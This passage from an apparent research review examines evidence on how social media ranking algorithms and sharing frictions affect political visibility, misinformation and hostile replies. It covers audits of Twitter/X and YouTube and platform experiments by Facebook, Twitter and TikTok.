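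The study found little support for the idea that ranking favours political extremes. Parties such as Vox in Spain, the AfD and Die Linke in Germany, and the National Rally in France generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country. This doesn't contradict the later findings on hostility, because a politician from a moderate party can write a hostile post. The results for news depended on whose ratings of media bias were used. Partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones under one organisation's ratings, but the partisan left gained relatively little under another's.

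Huszár and colleagues think their figures understate the effect of ranking, because people on the chronological feed still saw posts that users with ranked feeds had found and shared. This is a spillover of the kind described earlier.

By February 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter, its ranking was amplifying different accounts. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the feeds that Milli's team had collected. They matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of these 376 people saw each account. Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the ranked feeds of 179. The Associated Press appeared in the chronological feeds of 52 and the ranked feeds of 12. The Onion, The New York Times and the BBC also reached far fewer participants in the ranked feeds, while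 several right-wing commentators reached more.

Right-leaning accounts gained visibility among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. Efstratiou and colleagues then tested what else was associated with greater visibility. Holding other factors equal, an account that Musk had replied to or reposted reached about 1.5 more participants in the ranked feed. Accounts that posted more "agitating" material, meaning posts that stir up conflict, also gained visibility. After the researchers controlled for these and other differences, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over politically neutral ones, but left-leaning accounts were still at a disadvantage. The analysis therefore explains only part of the gap between left and right.

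The study also can't show that Musk's attention caused the extra visibility, since he may have replied to accounts that the algorithm was already promoting to him. The data were also collected at an unusual time. On 14 February, three days into the collection, the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk had created a special system for showing people his posts first.

These two audits covered the same platform less than three years apart. In 2020 ranking amplified elected politicians, but in the 2023 data government accounts lost visibility. The studies defined official accounts differently and covered different countries, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a finding about Twitter in one year is poor evidence about X in another year, and even weaker evidence about TikTok.

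### Feeds and personal values on X

In a more recent audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined whether X promotes posts that match people's values. The Stanford HAI article cited earlier is based on this research. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, who filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A browser extension collected their "For You" and "Following" feeds, and a language model trained on human judgements identified the values each post expressed.

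The researchers looked only at posts from accounts that participants followed, and checked which posts the algorithm promoted into "For You". This separates promotion from the addition of strangers' posts. For each person, they compared two rankings of the 19 values, one by how important each value was to the person and one by how strongly the algorithm favoured posts expressing it. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

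The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's choices among those accounts' posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's values. The researchers also compared people's values with the posts they reacted to.

| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
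| Posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people, and Democrats in particular, reply to posts to argue with them. X weights replies heavily, so it shows them more posts to argue with. This explanation is consistent with what X's former head of product wrote about ragebait, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers recorded 961 reactions from 149 people that they could match to values, and only 6.8% of reactions, or about 65, were replies. They call for a causal test with more data.

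Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* claims that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the paper suggest they engage more with content they agree with. The paper also did not measure outrage. It found that X promoted posts expressing tradition, conformity and security and demoted posts about caring. This is a problem for someone who values caring, but it need not involve any anger.

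The main finding is better supported. A replication again found a mismatch for Democrats (a correlation of −0.20), though the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04). Both the prediction model and the published weight on replies have changed since 2024, so the mismatch may now be larger or smaller.

### Agreeable posts and filter bubbles

The Twitter audits give little evidence that ranking confines people to like-minded posts. In Milli's data, the share of political posts from the reader's own side was 48% in the chronological feed and 50% in the ranked feed, while the share from the other side rose from 11% to 16%. Efstratiou and colleagues found that participants with the same politics had less distinctive sets of accounts in their ranked feeds than in their chronological ones. Most of the like-mindedness in people's feeds seems to come from their choices about whom to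 follow.

Critics have accused YouTube's recommendations of leading viewers from mild political videos to extreme ones. An early audit found that recommendations often guided viewers of "alt-lite" channels to more extreme "alt-right" ones, according to *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a 2026 review. Other audits sent bots to follow recommendations blindly and found a political slant in the videos they received. But a bot that has watched far-right videos will receive more of them. To blame the algorithm, researchers need to know whether a real person with the same history would have watched anything milder.

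Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared what people chose to watch with what YouTube recommended. They selected 125 real people's viewing histories, 93 of them heavy in far-right videos and 32 centrist. For each history, four bots watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, with one choosing the top "up next" video, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the homepage.

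The bots that followed recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than those seen by the bot that copied the person's own choices. The gap was small for centrists and larger for people who watched more far-right content. A burst of far-right viewing did not lead to increasingly extreme recommendations. When bots switched from a far-right history to a centrist one, far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, although a few remained on the homepage for at least 90.

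This is good evidence against the idea that viewers are passive and YouTube drags them towards extremism. It is weaker evidence about what people would watch if YouTube recommended nothing, because the real viewers were getting recommendations when they chose their videos, and their histories already reflect some of the algorithm's influence. The experiment compares accepting every recommendation with choosing among recommendations, searches, subscriptions and links.

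The experiment took place in early 2023, after YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce what it called borderline content, so the early critics could have been right about the older system. Nobody can now rebuild that system to check. The viewing records also covered only desktop computers, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

Bots may also differ from people in ways that affect what a platform recommends. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking*, point out that YouTube's recommendations can depend on the news sites a person visits, which Google records through trackers. A bot that copies only someone's YouTube history lacks this record. On TikTok, the pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found that accounts that passively watched partisan videos did not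 receive meaningfully partisan recommendations. The bots may have done too little to reveal their supposed politics, but an audit that stopped there would have reported no filter bubble.

This may help explain why TikTok audits disagree. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) reviews earlier studies, one of which found that the app showed new users more right-leaning videos but steered established users towards their own side. Another found that it steered accounts towards right-leaning videos even when they had started with left-leaning ones. The first result looks like a filter bubble for established users, while the second looks like a general tilt to the right that would show left-leaning users more opposing views.

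A feed full of posts people agree with does not necessarily make them more hostile to the other side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that reduced people's exposure to such posts and found no sign that they had been driving polarisation. An audit can count the posts people see, but measuring how those posts affect them requires changing the feed and following its users over time.

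## Randomised tests of prompts before sharing and posting

A platform can measure what a prompt does by showing it to a random half of a group of users and comparing the two halves. Facebook, Twitter and TikTok have published results from such tests. In each case the targeted behaviour became less common, but none of the companies reported the effect on retention.

### Facebook's warning screen for COVID links

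*Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* (2022), by Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and other Facebook employees, describes a screen that Facebook showed people after they pressed "Share" and before the window where they could add a comment. Facebook used versions of this screen for several kinds of post, including news more than 90 days old. The published test covered links that software identified as being about COVID-19 by matching words and phrases.

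The screen showed a notice that the post mentioned COVID-19, gave basic facts about the linked website, and directed users to Facebook's own COVID information page. It didn't indicate whether the link was true, and it appeared for both reliable and unreliable links. Users could press "Continue" to share the post, or cancel by pressing "Go back" or clicking outside the screen. Facebook split users into two equally sized groups and showed the screen to only one. The paper doesn't give the size of the groups or the length of the test.

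People who saw the screen cancelled 45.82% of their shares, but only 4.51% by pressing "Go back". In nine out of ten cancellations, they clicked outside the screen. Some of them probably had second thoughts, but others may have been annoyed, tapped the wrong place, or wanted another look at the post before trying again. People in the control group could also back out, by closing the comment window, and Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues don't report how often they did. The 45.82% is therefore not the proportion of shares that the screen prevented. Calculating that would require comparing completed shares in the two groups, and the paper compares only views.

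| Links | Change in all views | Change in views of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| All links | −0.44% | −5.25% |
| Health links | −1.53% | −12.90% |

Misinformation here means posts that outside fact-checkers had marked as such. Views of it fell about twelve times as much as views of links in general, and for health links about eight times as much. This suggests that people dropped doubtful links more often than sound ones.

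Part of the gap may arise because the screen appeared only on COVID links, which probably made up a larger share of misinformation than of links in general. Suppose COVID links accounted for 5% of all views and half of misinformation views, and the screen cut views of every COVID link by 10%, whether true or false. Total views would fall by 0.5% and misinformation views by 5%, which is close to what Facebook found.

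The health figures are harder to explain this way. An unselective screen could have produced them only if COVID accounted for less than about an eighth of the views of health links, which seems unlikely during the pandemic. But misinformation might depend more than other links on ordinary people sharing it. If so, a screen that stopped good and bad shares equally would still cut views of misinformation more. The paper doesn't give cancel rates for true and false COVID links, which would show whether the screen was selective.

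Spillover also makes the estimate incomplete. When a user cancels a share, the friends who would have seen the link may be in the untreated group or outside the test, so the full reduction could be larger, as Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues acknowledge. It is unclear why the treated group saw less misinformation. The ranking may have adjusted to their cancelled shares and shown them fewer links of that kind. A platform that imposes friction on everyone, as Twitter did with its quote prompt in 2020, gets the whole effect but has no untreated group for comparison.

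The 0.44% fall in link views is the only evidence of what the platform loses. The fall is small, but the paper reports neither active time nor retention.

### Twitter's prompt before offensive replies

Twitter's test of a prompt before posting is better documented. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, who all worked for Twitter at the time, describe it in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022). They wanted to catch people in a "hot state", their term for when someone is about to post something they may regret.

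Software scored English-language replies for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks, after being trained on tweets that people had labelled. If a reply scored above a threshold, a message displayed the text and let the writer post it unchanged, edit it or delete it. Nobody received more than two prompts a day. Before the test, the researchers had five people judge each of 1,929 replies that would have triggered the prompt. In 95% of cases, a majority called the reply toxic. The prompt would therefore rarely accuse people unfairly, but the check didn't measure how many offensive replies the software missed.

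Twitter assigned people to a group when they first wrote a reply that qualified for the prompt, so the test excluded the great majority of users, who would never have seen it. The test ran from 26 February to 8 April 2021 and included 219,052 people, half of whom received prompts.

Users posted 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The researchers compared 100 of the revisions with the original drafts and found that 37 were less offensive, 60 were equally offensive and 3 were more offensive. In 23 cases the writer had changed nothing of substance, and in 18 the writer had disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. About 17% of prompts worked as intended, meaning that the user either cancelled the reply or made it less offensive.

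Over the six weeks, people in the control group posted an average of 6.20 offensive replies and people in the prompted group 5.80, a reduction of 6.4%. This is much less than 17% because only about 2.1 of the control group's 6.20 replies per person met all the conditions for a prompt, partly because of the daily limit. Stopping or softening a sixth of those removes about 0.3 offensive replies per person. The other 0.1 seems to come from later behaviour, since people who had received prompts went on to write fewer replies that qualified.

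That later change was larger at higher reply counts. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer people in the prompted group wrote a second qualifying reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. (The paper's discussion section gives 20% for five or more, which doesn't match its table.) Prompted users may have learned some restraint, but they may also have learned which words set off the prompt. The test can't separate these explanations, because the same software triggered the prompts and counted the offensive replies. If it missed every swear word that users disguised when editing, those edits would account for about a fifth of the measured reduction.

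The prompts also had a spillover effect, as people outside the test behaved slightly better. Of their responses to tweets from users who were shown a prompt, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% of their responses to equivalent tweets in the control group.

### Did the offensive-reply prompt cost Twitter anything?

People in the prompted group posted an average of 201.5 replies, compared with 198.8 in the control group. The difference could easily be chance, but the uncertainty is small enough that a fall of much more than 1% is unlikely. People who leave Twitter also stop replying, so a large loss of users would probably have lowered this average. The test is therefore good evidence that the prompt didn't drive many writers away within six weeks, but it didn't measure what happened after that or how much time people spent on the platform.

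The prompt might help retain the people who receive offensive replies. Twitter quoted the product manager behind the prompt as saying that harmful language was one of the main reasons people left. But Katsaros and colleagues randomised the writers of offensive replies, not the targets, and didn't report whether the targets stayed longer.

Twitter reported that people writing in English in the United States changed or deleted their replies just over 30% of the time after seeing the prompt, compared with around 47% for people writing in Portuguese in Brazil. These figures include edits that changed nothing of substance, so they don't show that the prompt reduced abuse more in Brazil.

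### Getting used to a prompt

Both companies found that people respond less to a prompt after seeing it several times, which researchers call habituation. Among Facebook users who saw the COVID screen at least ten times, the cancel rate fell by 25 percentage points between the first and tenth showing, levelling off at around the fifth. Facebook followed the same people throughout, so a change in who was seeing the screen can't explain the fall.

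Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues take the levelling off as evidence that the screen remained useful, and it does show that people kept cancelling some shares. But the fall in cancellations has two possible explanations. People may have stopped paying attention to the message, or they may at first have clicked outside the screen to dismiss it, found that this cancelled their share, and learned to press "Continue". In the second case, many of the early cancellations were mistakes, and losing them did no harm.

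On Twitter, users cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt and a smaller proportion at each later one. Users who often wrote offensive replies were about as likely as others to cancel or revise at their first prompt. Katsaros and colleagues suggest that some people had begun to reconsider before pressing "Reply", so the drafts that still triggered a prompt were the ones they really meant. If this is right, the falling response rate is partly a sign that the prompts worked. The researchers still recommend changing the wording and design of prompts from time to time.

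Habituation matters less for a prompt that people rarely see. In the Twitter test, 63% of participants wrote only one qualifying reply in six weeks, and 8% wrote five or more. Facebook's screen, which appeared on every COVID link, would have lost its effect faster on anyone who shared such links daily. A test's average also includes everyone's first encounter with the prompt, so it will tend to overstate how people respond once the prompt is permanent.

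The Twitter data also give a rough check on Jahn and colleagues' simulation, in which people who saw a single prompt shared by quality from then on. Real users also seemed to learn from prompts, but much less, as the prompts reduced the number who wrote a second offensive reply by only 4.3%.

### TikTok's warning on unverified videos

In February 2021 TikTok began putting a banner on videos that fact-checkers had reviewed but could neither confirm nor refute. When someone tried to share one of these videos, TikTok used a pop-up to ask whether they were sure. Northeastern University describes a red "cancel" button and a transparent "share anyway" button, so the design nudged people towards cancelling.

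TikTok product manager Gina Hernandez wrote that in a test of this approach, viewers shared the flagged videos 24% less often, and likes on them fell by 7%. *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok*, by Irrational Labs, which helped design the prompts, adds that the 24% came from a comparison with a control group. Neither account gives the number of users, the length of the test or any measure of time spent on TikTok.

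The reduction is large, but the test added both friction (the pop-up) and information (the banner), and the banner may have caused much of the reduction. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024) summarises 21 survey experiments, with over 14,000 participants, in which warning labels alone reduced the sharing of misinformation by about 25%. Those labels came from fact-checkers and appeared mostly on false posts, so they were stronger than a banner saying that nobody had verified the video. Still, TikTok's banner could have had some effect without the pop-up. The fall in likes supports this, because liking a video did not trigger the pop-up.

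The videos were also unverified, and some, especially during breaking news, would have turned out to be true. TikTok didn't report how many, so a fall in shares of these videos is only a rough measure of a fall in misinformation.

### What makes people stop

A warning can change what people believe about a post, remind them that they care about accuracy, or make sharing too much effort. The difference matters because the extra effort also discourages people from sharing true posts. *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment designed to separate these effects.

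They recruited 3,501 American Twitter users through a paid survey panel during the 2022 midterm elections. Each participant saw four political tweets, two true and two false. One of the false ones claimed that the Supreme Court had voted to ban condoms. Participants could then choose one tweet to share on their own account, or none. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of this task:

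- The control group went straight to the choice.
- A second group learned that they would have to confirm their choice with an extra click.
- A third group read a reminder to think carefully because a lot of false news circulates on social media.
- A fourth group could look at fact-checks of the two false tweets.
- A fifth group rated the accuracy and political slant of all four tweets before choosing.

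The table gives the percentage of the control group that chose each kind of tweet and, for the other groups, the difference in percentage points.

| Step before sharing | Chose a false tweet | Chose a true tweet |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 28.0% | 29.7% |
| Extra click | −3.6 | no effect |
| Reminder about false news | −11.5 | +8.1 |
| Offer of fact-checks | −13.6 | −7.8 |
| Rating the tweets first | −14.1 | no clear effect |

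The fact-checks and the reminder reduced false sharing by similar amounts, but the fact-checks also put people off sharing true tweets, while the reminder had the opposite effect. To explain this, Guriev and colleagues built a model in which a person's benefit from sharing a tweet is

Benefit = *a* + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*P* + *b*₃*TP*

*T* is how likely the person thinks the tweet is to be true, *P* is how well it fits their politics, and *a* is the tweet's general appeal. The *b* values measure how much the person cares about truth, about politics, and about having both together. People share their best option if its benefit outweighs the time and effort of sharing it.

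An intervention can act on any of these parts. If it changes people's beliefs, *T* and *P* change. If it makes people think harder about their reputation for being well informed, the *b* values change, and people share more true tweets and fewer false ones. If it makes sharing more tiresome, the cost rises and people share less of everything. The researchers measured *T* and *P* by asking all participants to rate the tweets. They estimated the *b* values from people's choice of tweet, and the cost from how many people shared anything.

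Changes in belief explained very little of the effect on sharing, even for the fact-checks. Nearly three-quarters of the people offered fact-checks opened at least one, but the offer lowered the group's average estimate of the probability that a false tweet was true by only 6.2 percentage points. Concern for reputation and the cost of sharing together had about ten times as much influence as beliefs. The reminder raised concern for reputation the most and required little more effort than an extra click. The fact-checks also made people think about reputation, but reading them took time, and some participants apparently gave up on sharing altogether. However, the model's "cost" term also includes any fall in sharing that the tweets' ratings can't explain, including the effect of discouragement.

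The extra click, the purest example of friction in the experiment, seems to have had the smallest effect. But the main outcome was the first click on a tweet, before the extra confirmation. It therefore measured how people responded to the prospect of another click, and missed anyone who gave up when they reached it. In the control group, 57.7% chose a tweet, but only 11.3% completed every step needed to post it. *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* (Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev, 2022), which reports an earlier experiment with Facebook users, found that each additional click substantially reduced the sharing of false statements.

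There is also reason to doubt the reminder's most attractive result, the 8.1-point rise in sharing of true tweets. Participants could choose only one tweet from a list, so if the reminder put someone off a false tweet, they had a true one to choose instead. A person scrolling through a real feed has no such list and might share nothing.

### Reminders that block nothing

The reminder in that experiment appeared on its own screen just before the decision. A platform can also remind people about accuracy without interrupting them, for example in an advertisement. People can scroll past an ad, and it adds no step to sharing, so it isn't friction. The platform doesn't have to judge individual posts either, so the ad could work on claims no fact-checker has seen.

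*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports tests of such ads by separate teams on Facebook and Twitter. Meta's researchers ran the Facebook test in January and February 2023 with about 33 million American users. Over three weeks, the treated users received an average of 3.2 accuracy ads in place of ordinary ones. Some ads gave tips for thinking critically, and one was a nine-second video about emotional language.

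In the hour after the first ad, people who had shared misinformation the week before were 2.6% less likely, in relative terms, to share any than similar people in the control group. The ads had no detectable effect on the other 93.5% of users, who had shared none the week before and so had little to cut back. Other kinds of sharing didn't fall significantly. Over the full three weeks, Meta's researchers found no significant reduction in misinformation, even among the previous sharers.

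The Twitter team showed ads more often, in three campaigns in 2021 and 2022 with 75,763 users who had recently posted material of doubtful quality. Treated users were due to see about three ads a day for at least eight days, and the team rotated 50 videos to stop people from getting used to them. Low-quality sharing fell by 3.7% among users assigned to see the ads. Twitter delivered ads to only about 60% of them, and the researchers estimate a 6.3% fall among those who saw one. They found no sign that the effect faded during the campaigns.

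Those percentages leave out a fourth campaign, with 81,290 less active users who hadn't shared low-quality links recently. The researchers found no effect in this group, and when they pooled all four campaigns, the reduction shrank to 0.8%, which could be chance. Separating the groups makes sense because an ad can't reduce sharing that wasn't going to happen, and the Facebook data show the same pattern. But a platform that showed the ads to everybody should expect the smaller result.

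The measures were also rough. In two of the three main campaigns, researchers counted retweets that linked to poorly rated news sites. In the third, they counted hashtags associated with a Canadian protest against vaccine rules, which a person could use without sharing anything false. They also found no significant change in the fraction of people's tweets that was low quality, although total sharing of other material held steady.

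### Why the field results are smaller

In Guriev and colleagues' survey, a reminder cut false sharing by 41% in relative terms, but the best estimate in the field was 6.3%. Survey participants had to read the reminder and then immediately decide about four political tweets. People on Facebook or Twitter might not notice an ad, or might forget it before they next saw a false claim. False claims on real feeds may also be more believable than those researchers pick for surveys, and a reminder to consider accuracy won't stop someone from sharing a claim they think is true.

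Survey results also conflict with one another. In *Shoves, nudges and combating misinformation*, Porter, Wood and colleagues (2024) found no reduction in willingness to share false posts from an accuracy reminder. A blunter message, which told people that they had the power to make a difference and should call out fake news, reduced willingness to share false posts by 0.2 points on a six-point scale, but it also made people less willing to share true ones.

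The field tests also cast doubt on the simulation described earlier, in which Pisani and colleagues assumed that an accuracy prompt reduces the sharing of untrustworthy sources by about 10% for a whole month. Lin and Pennycook report a smaller effect on Facebook, which they could detect for an hour but not over three weeks. With occasional ads, the benefit would be well below the already small one in the simulation.

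*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily such studies can go wrong. The researchers drew on a list of 967,640 accounts for two Twitter ad campaigns in 2021 and 2022. Their ad was a 30-second "inoculation" video, not an accuracy reminder, and it taught people to recognise emotional manipulation. The control group got a video about how children learn. The researchers expected people who saw the inoculation video to post less angry or fearful material and fewer links to unreliable sites.

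Roozenbeek and colleagues found no meaningful change. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of tweets with links pointed to unreliable sites in both groups. But Twitter's privacy rules limited the ads to a random 30% or so of the listed accounts, and only about a quarter of those users saw a video. The researchers estimate that roughly 7.5% of the sample was exposed, but they couldn't identify which people. If the video had reduced unreliable links by 6% among the people who saw it, the average across the whole treated group would have fallen by less than half a percent. Despite its size, the study therefore gives little evidence that the video fails.

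Roozenbeek and colleagues then compared posts from before and after the start of the second campaign, using periods that ranged from one hour to the whole of their data. The results varied with the period, and some were statistically significant in opposite directions. They attribute this to noise, since so few people had seen the video. This is a reason for some caution about Facebook's 2.6% reduction, which also depends on a one-hour window. But the Facebook test had far better control over who received the ads, and the reduction appeared among the people who had misinformation to cut back on, as one would expect from a real effect.

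## Sharing limits imposed on every user

When a platform changes sharing for all its users at once, the measured effect includes spillovers between users, which a test on a random group mostly misses. These spillovers can be large because people reshare what others share. Suppose each share of a post leads, on average, to 1.2 more. One initial share then leads to about six shares in the tenth round. If friction prevents a quarter of the shares in every round, the average drops to 0.9, and the tenth round has only about a third of a share. A test on 1% of users would show the drop of a quarter but not the much larger drop by the tenth round, since the other 99% would keep sharing as before.

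When a platform changes sharing for every user at once, there is no untreated group, so researchers have to compare the platform before and after the change. That comparison also picks up the effects of whatever else happened at the time. Twitter changed its repost button for everyone two weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. That same autumn, Facebook removed reshared posts from some volunteers' feeds and kept a comparison group.

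### Twitter's prompt to quote instead of repost

A repost passes on someone else's post unchanged, while a quote adds a comment. Under Twitter's new design, pressing the repost button opened the window for writing a quote. Users could still send an ordinary repost by leaving it blank, so the friction was one extra step and an invitation to comment. Twitter (2020) hoped people would think about why they were passing a post on and add their own views.

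Published accounts give two start dates for the prompt, 9 and 20 October 2020. Twitter announced it on 9 October and began testing it that day with some users of its website. It introduced the prompt worldwide on 20 October, so its effects are best judged from that date.

On 12 November Twitter (2020) reported that reposts had fallen by 23% and quotes had risen by 26%, while the two together had fallen by 20%. These percentages reveal how rare quotes were to begin with. If there were *q* quotes for every 1,000 reposts before the change, then

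−230 + 0.26*q* = −0.20 × (1,000 + *q*)

which gives a *q* of about 65.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 1,000 | 770 | −230 |
| Quotes | 65 | 82 | +17 |
| Together | 1,065 | 852 | −213 |

People wrote about 17 extra quotes for every 230 fewer reposts. Twitter rounded its percentages, so the true number of extra quotes could be anywhere from 11 to 23, but the prompt clearly reduced reposting far more than it increased quoting.

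Twitter concluded in November that the prompt had slowed the spread of misleading information by reducing sharing in general, and left it in place for further study. It ended the prompt on 16 December. By then it had found that 45% of the extra quotes contained a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. At that rate, only about five of the 17 extra quotes in the table would have had 25 characters or more.

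Twitter judged the prompt in November by how much people shared and in December by whether their comments added anything. It never reported that the fall in sharing had worn off. It also published no measure of misinformation for the prompt, so the November conclusion is an inference. If people share less overall, they share less that is misleading, provided they don't keep sharing misleading posts and cut back only on the rest.

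### Which news outlets lost reposts

Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, used over 160,000 tweets by US news outlets to compare how often people reposted them before and just after the change. Reposts fell by more than 15% on average. They then compared the falls for outlets that differed in political slant and factual reliability, as rated by outside organisations. These comparisons partly make up for the lack of a control group. A surge of interest in news before an election would distort the average fall, but it would distort the comparison between two kinds of outlet only if it affected them differently.

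Ershov and Morales found that, under the prompt, outlets with low ratings for factual reliability lost no more reposts than more reliable ones and may have lost fewer. An earlier version of the paper (Ershov and Morales, 2021) reported a relatively larger fall for the reliable outlets. It also found that unreliable outlets lost more on Facebook, which changed its ranking before the same election to make some content less visible. A platform can aim a ranking change at particular sources, whereas this prompt treated every post alike.

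Ershov and Morales conclude that the policy failed. Twitter could still be right that fewer misleading posts spread, because reposts of unreliable outlets fell slightly. But people scroll through a limited number of posts, and if reliable and unreliable news become scarcer at the same rate, the mix of news they see stays the same. In Jahn and colleagues' simulation, friction that taught users nothing had this result. Facebook's COVID screen seemed more selective, but it covered only one subject and also showed facts about the linked website.

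The political difference was larger. Although Twitter applied the same rule to every user, reposts fell by about 20% for left-wing outlets and 5% for right-wing ones. If each side had started with 100 reposts, the left would have ended with 80 and the right with 95, raising the right's share from 50% to 54%.

Ershov and Morales think the reason is that conservatives were more likely to ignore the prompt. They tested several other explanations, including bots, the tone of the tweets, and outlets' criticism of technology companies, but none accounted for the gap. They also followed individual users who shared news and found that the conservatives among them changed their behaviour less.

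The election could have produced the same pattern if it made conservatives keener than liberals to share political news in those weeks. To check, Ershov and Morales looked at tweets by college football teams. Teams from colleges in mostly Republican counties lost fewer reposts than teams from mostly Democratic ones. A county's vote is only a rough guide to the politics of a team's followers, but this is a good check because football has little to do with the election. The comparison doesn't explain why conservatives paid less attention to the prompt. They may have trusted Twitter less or had different sharing habits.

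The 15% can't be credited to the prompt alone. Twitter also removed some recommended posts from timelines on 20 October, so people had fewer chances to repost them. In the same weeks, it labelled about 300,000 potentially misleading election posts. Twitter told the US Senate that people then quoted these posts an estimated 29% less, partly because of a warning shown before sharing. The labelled posts were only 0.2% of all US election posts, so they probably had little effect on the totals.

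Traffic from Twitter to the outlets' websites fell, and it fell more for liberal outlets. A platform's internal test probably wouldn't record this effect, since the lost visits were to other companies' sites.

### Whether the prompt made people think

Twitter wanted people to deliberate before they shared. In *The effect of affordance on deliberation when retweeting*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of deliberation in the posts of 82,617 American users between August 2020 and January 2021. They compared each user's quote tweets from while the prompt was in place with that user's quote tweets from before it, so lasting differences between users could not affect the result. They used software to detect whether a quote tweet gave reasons, engaged with what someone had said, or showed respect for other views.

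| | Before the prompt | During the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes that gave reasons or evidence | 22.8% | 21.5% |
| Quotes that asked a genuine question or responded to others | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| Quotes that showed empathy or respect | 39.2% | 36.7% |
| Average length of the comment | 71 characters | 67 characters |
| Average time from the original post to the quote | 8.0 days | 8.2 days |

Only the delay changed in the hoped-for direction, by getting longer, and it is the weakest of these measures. It is counted from when the original author posts, not from when the user sees the post, and a few people quoting very old posts raise the average to eight days. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the unusually crowded feeds around the election may also have delayed people's responses.

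The prompt seems to have lowered the average quality of quotes by adding careless ones to those people would have written anyway. Someone who typed "This" instead of reposting silently lowered the average without being any less thoughtful than before. For Twitter's purposes, a careless quote is neither much better nor much worse than the silent repost it replaced.

Zhang and colleagues report that the prompt made people who already quoted often more deliberative, but their estimates support a weaker claim. The more a person had quoted before, the smaller the decline in their quotes. But the model predicts an improvement in reasoning only for people whose posts were already about two-thirds quotes, and longer comments only above about 84%. Quotes made up less than 7% of posts in the whole sample.

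The effect on hostility is harder to assess. According to Platformer's *Twitter adds friction*, quote tweets had been famous for hostility since their introduction in 2015, because people used them to hold up bad tweets for criticism. A prompt that encouraged quoting might have produced more public scolding. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in incivility, but their software classed only about one quote in 10,000 as uncivil. That is implausibly low for American Twitter during an election, and a measure that detects almost no incivility can't show whether it rose.

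In the same data, the before-and-after change depends on the method used to measure it. Average reposts per user in this sample rose from 5.7 to 6.0 a day during the prompt, a period when Twitter reported a 23% fall worldwide. Yet the model that compares each user with their own past behaviour gives a fall of about 22%. Both results could be true if most people reposted less while a few very active users reposted much more because of the election. Twitter did not explain what comparison it used for its own figure.

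Based on the counts and average lengths in Zhang and colleagues' data, the additional quotes would have averaged about 60 characters, which is hard to reconcile with Twitter's statement that 70% of them had fewer than 25. Americans may have written longer quotes than users elsewhere that autumn. The study also gets the prompt's dates slightly wrong, treating it as lasting from 23 October to 28 December. It therefore counts nearly two weeks of ordinary reposting as part of the prompt period, which would make the prompt's effects look smaller than they were.

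After Twitter restored the old button, these users still quoted more than they had in the summer, 0.84 times a day compared with 0.70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some had formed a habit. But the period after the change was mostly January 2021, when people had other reasons to comment because of the attack on the US Capitol.

### Removing recommendations, and what Twitter lost

Twitter used to show people posts from accounts they didn't follow if someone they did follow had liked the post or followed its author. On 20 October it also stopped doing this and stopped sending notifications about such posts, a change that added no friction to sharing. Twitter reasoned that pressing "like" takes too little thought to justify spreading a post to strangers.

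Three weeks later Twitter reported no statistically significant difference in the prevalence of misinformation and no meaningful drop in reports of abuse. It restored the recommendations because many people were missing new conversations and accounts to follow.

This result is evidence against the idea that recommendations from outside a user's network are a major source of misinformation, but Twitter gave no numbers, so the test may have been too imprecise to detect a modest effect. Twitter had also already stopped its systems from recommending posts with misinformation labels, so the recommendations it removed in October may have been no worse than the posts that replaced them.

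Twitter (2021) later told shareholders that the election changes it had discontinued had a combined "small but measurable negative impact" on the number of people using the service each day. It said it had expected this and that the effort was well worth it. Besides the quote prompt and the removed recommendations, the changes included a rule that trending topics in the "For You" tab in the United States had to carry an explanation. Users reported fewer trends and related posts under that rule, but the tab offered them less.

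The number of daily users is a better guide to retention than anything in the published tests of prompts, but unfortunately Twitter gave neither the size of the loss nor each change's share of it. The missing recommendations may have caused the whole loss, with no contribution from the prompt. The letter also gives the wrong date for the prompt's withdrawal, 12 November, which is five weeks before Twitter actually withdrew it.

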